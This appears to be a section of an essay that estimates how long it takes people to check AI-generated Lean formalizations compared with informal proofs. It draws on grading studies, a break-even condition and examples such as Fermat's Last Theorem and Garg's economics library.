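Lee and colleagues found verification the most time-consuming part of formalizing 430 algebra exercises, but they do not report hours either. Their two-person review may also need to be repeated, because when an update to Lean or Mathlib affects a statement, one person revises it and another reviews it again.

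Writing a formal proof takes far longer than reading a statement. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) gave six problems with informal proofs to seven people who knew at least some Lean. Each person formalized both the statement and the proof of every problem, using AI tools for three problems and no AI tools for the other three. The recordings total more than 80 hours, or about two hours per problem for each person.

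In a mid-2025 study, AI tools raised the share of correct formalizations by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 50. They had no clear effect on time. The estimate was 7 minutes longer with AI, but the interval ran from 44 minutes shorter to 57 minutes longer. Coding agents became popular only after the study, so its timings are weak evidence of how long the work takes now.

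Much of those two hours presumably went into proofs, which the kernel can check for the reviewer. One of the problems, however, was harder to state than to prove. It involved counting the ways to cover a 2 × 3 board with two dominoes and two single squares. The counting is easy on paper, but describing boards, pieces and coverings in Lean is cumbersome, and a reviewer would have to read that description.

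### Minutes per informal proof

Experts take tens of minutes to grade an AI-written proof. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts grade more than 1,300 proofs of university-level theorems. The work took over 1,000 hours, or about 45 minutes per proof. Two experts graded each proof where possible, so each expert spent perhaps 22 minutes on a proof, including marking errors and justifying the score.

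*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) used easier material, mostly high-school competition problems. In four weeks, 13 judges labelled 5,062 proofs correct or incorrect, and about a tenth of the proofs had two judges. That makes about 15 readings per judge per day. A judge working eight hours every day would have had 31 minutes for each, so the actual time per reading was probably well below that.

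These readers also make mistakes. Where two judges read the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives p ≈ 5%. If judges tend to miss the same errors, the true rate is higher. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions would not have prevented them.

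On the research-level problems in *IMProofBench* (2025), pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the reasoning contained faulty logic. Sometimes the second grader rejected a proof because they did not know that a theorem cited by the model existed. Gaps in knowledge can therefore mislead readers of informal proofs, as they can mislead Lean readers who don't know Mathlib's definitions.

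None of these figures covers a referee reading a research paper, which takes much longer. Papers can also be released with errors before anyone referees them. According to the Xena post, three papers in OpenAI's October release have since been retracted because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code.

### Definitions set the cost

A long proof costs the reader of a formal statement nothing, but every definition that nobody trustworthy has checked adds to the work.

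Fermat's Last Theorem is the ideal case because the proof is 13 million lines long, but a Lean expert can check the two-line statement in minutes. Running the proof through Lean takes more effort. When Buzzard tried to compile it, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The classification of finite simple groups and the Hodge conjecture are at the other extreme. The file that states the classification imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of them (2%) are crucial definitions. A person might not have to read all of the 10,000 lines that the statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on, because some may be proofs of supporting facts, which the kernel can check.

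Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, also compared the size of the Lean proofs with the size of the formal statements, for the ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. The proofs fill 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. This ratio exaggerates how much reading is saved by checking only the statements, because people would otherwise read the informal proofs, which are much shorter than the Lean proofs.

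The statement files also introduce 218 definitions of their own. The statement about multicolour Ramsey numbers has 3, while the one about spherical codes has 60. The statement on the closest vector problem, a question in complexity theory, has 40, including its own versions of Turing machines and the class NP. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, even if that makes the files longer.

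The formal statement of OpenAI's result on Connes's rigidity conjecture has 223 lines and 22 definitions. Kallel and El Louadi say the right person could read it in an afternoon, but in the same paper they expect a specialist to need days to decide whether the definitions together express what Connes conjectured. Both estimates are guesses, and the difference between them shows how little anyone knows about how long such a check takes.

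### The break-even condition

Let s be the time to compare the formal theorem with its source, d the time to check the definitions that are not already trusted, and p the time to check the informal proof. The formal check is faster when

s + d < p

Both readers also have to understand the informal theorem, so the comparison leaves out that time. The next table gives some examples. The 22 minutes come from the grading of university-level proofs, and the 4 hours are a generous reading of "an afternoon" for the 223 lines. The other values are assumptions, guided by the measurements above where available.

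| Case | s + d | p | Faster check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problem, definitions in Mathlib | 5 min + 0 | 15 min | Formal, by 10 min |
| Textbook theorem, definitions in Mathlib | 10 min + 0 | 22 min | Formal, by 12 min |
| Textbook theorem, one definition missing | 10 min + 15 min | 22 min | Informal, by 3 min |
| Research theorem, 223 lines to read; proof of 30 pages at an hour each | 4 h in total | 30 h | Formal, by 26 h |

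The result for contest problems is fragile, because the informal check is slightly faster if a statement takes 16 minutes to check, the upper limit for FormalMATH. Many contest proofs are also very short. To check that a² + b² = 2 implies ab ≤ 1, a reader only has to see that (a − b)² is not negative, which takes less time than reading the Lean statement carefully.

The time estimate for the research theorem can be further off without changing the conclusion. Even if checking its definitions takes three eight-hour days instead of an afternoon, checking the formal statement still saves 6 hours.

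Under the same assumptions, a person who reads 223 lines in 4 hours reads about 56 lines an hour, so one page of informal proof takes roughly as long as 56 lines of definitions. The following table applies this ratio to the statements above.

| Statement | Lines to read | Time | Length of informal proof that takes as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 2 | 2 min | A few lines |
| Connes's conjecture, OpenAI's result | 223 | 4 h | 4 pages |
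| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 | 100 h | 100 pages |
| Hodge conjecture | over 10,000 | about 180 h | about 180 pages |

Reading a long list of definitions can still save time if the informal proof is long enough. The informal proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of journal pages, so 100 hours spent on definitions would be much quicker than reading it. But a 50-page proof of the Hodge conjecture would be quicker to read than the definitions behind the formal statement.

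Reusing definitions also reduces the checking time per theorem. If ten theorems share the same definitions and one trusted person checks those definitions for everybody, the 180 hours for the Hodge conjecture would fall to 18 per theorem. Mathlib shares definitions this way, which is why the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes so little time to check.

The condition leaves out the cost of producing a formal proof. Garg (2026), in *ECONCSLIB*, estimates that the AI use behind 13 finished papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost $16,416 at list prices, or roughly $900 per paper. This cost matters to an author deciding whether to formalize a paper, but not to a reader whose paper already comes with a Lean proof.

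The two checks also give different levels of assurance, even when they take equally long. After the formal check, the main remaining risk is a mistake in the statement, while the reader of an informal proof may have missed a mistake anywhere in it. But Kallel and El Louadi point out that following an informal proof also tests the statement, because the argument makes sense only if the objects do. A person who reads only the formal statement loses this check and learns nothing about why the theorem is true. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) argues for this trade because the time saved on checking steps can go into judging whether the result matters and whether its proof is insightful.

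AI may also shorten the informal check. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave their judges AI-written lists of possible problems in each proof, the judges reported that they worked faster and found errors more accurately. Results were mixed when Sorani and colleagues gave summaries of the informal proofs to AI judges working alone. The share of verdicts that wrongly called a proof correct fell from 7.1% to 4.9%, but the share of correct proofs that the judges failed to recognize rose from 28.4% to 35.8%.

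### Knowing both Lean and the mathematics

These times are for a reader who knows both Lean and the subject, and few people do. Kallel and El Louadi want the Connes statement checked by a specialist in von Neumann algebras who also reads Lean fluently. OpenAI's records list an AI agent as the reviewer of the ten results.

A team can divide the work between a Lean expert and a mathematician, as the judges of the Ramanujan Challenge did, but then both have to spend time on the same statement and discuss it.

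Garg's library for economics and computation shows what happens without a Lean expert. It contains complete formalizations of 20 papers, 14 of them Garg's own. AI agents wrote all of the Lean code, nearly a million lines including the code for four partly formalized papers. For each paper, a short file collects the definitions and theorems that a person should compare with the source. Garg calls this comparison the key bottleneck, and people have done little of it so far.

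Garg knows the mathematics but admits to being unable to tell whether this definition, shown with a shortened name, is right:

```
def thompson_sampling {V : Type*} [Fintype V] [DecidableEq V] [Nonempty V]
    (belief : PMF (V → ℝ)) (policy : PMF V) : Prop :=
  ∃ tie_breaker : (V → ℝ) → V,
    (∀ (profile : V → ℝ) (v : V),
      profile v ≤ profile (tie_breaker profile)) ∧
    policy = belief.bind (fun profile => PMF.pure (tie_breaker profile))
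```

Thompson sampling chooses among options with uncertain rewards by drawing one possible set of rewards at random, according to current beliefs, and picking the option that is best in that draw. The Lean text follows this closely: `belief` is a distribution over sets of rewards, `tie_breaker` picks a best option from each set, and `policy` is the resulting distribution of choices.

`PMF`, Mathlib's name for a discrete probability distribution, restricts the definition to beliefs that put all their probability on a countable set of outcomes. This excludes continuous beliefs, such as a bell curve over the possible rewards, which Thompson sampling often uses. Whether the restriction matters depends on the paper. Someone who knows Mathlib can spot it immediately, but a reader who knows only Thompson sampling has no reason to suspect it.

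Learning Lean takes time up front, so it saves time overall only if the reader checks enough theorems. Suppose it takes 100 hours to learn to read statements reliably. A reader who saves 12 minutes per textbook theorem has to check 500 theorems to recover that time, while one who saves 26 hours per research theorem has to check four.

### Back-translation and side-by-side displays

Translating the formal statement into English might let mathematicians check it without learning Lean. Garg's dashboard shows the paper's statement and the Lean statement, along with a back-translation by a model that has not seen the paper. The reader records whether the two statements match.

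Back-translation can hide mistakes from a reader who doesn't know Lean, just as it can from an automated judge. A model could easily describe `belief` as "a probability distribution over rewards", which sounds like the textbook definition but leaves out the restriction to discrete distributions. Garg acknowledges that the automated checks may repeat mistakes made in the translation, because the same agent software does both. Garg leaves open whether such checks are good enough even for proofs in conference submissions, and thinks they may not be enough when the stakes are high.

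*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) uses back-translation for undergraduates who know no Lean. A student writes a proof in ordinary language, the system translates it into Lean, and the student can click on a step to see in English how the system interpreted it. The student knows what the step was supposed to mean, so they can notice a clear misreading, but they may miss one that depends on a Lean definition.

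Biyani and colleagues built a dashboard that made formalization more than three times as fast for a Lean expert. Their result does not show that such a dashboard can replace the expert's knowledge.

Other tools reduce how much the expert has to read. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes LeanTrail, in which a program shortlists Lean statements that might correspond to a theorem in a paper, and a language model labels how each one relates to the theorem. Lean Atlas uses the dependencies between Lean definitions and theorems to narrow down what a person must review. For a statement like the classification of finite simple groups, that could mean picking out the 5,600 lines that matter from 250,000, but someone who knows both Lean and group theory would still have to read them.
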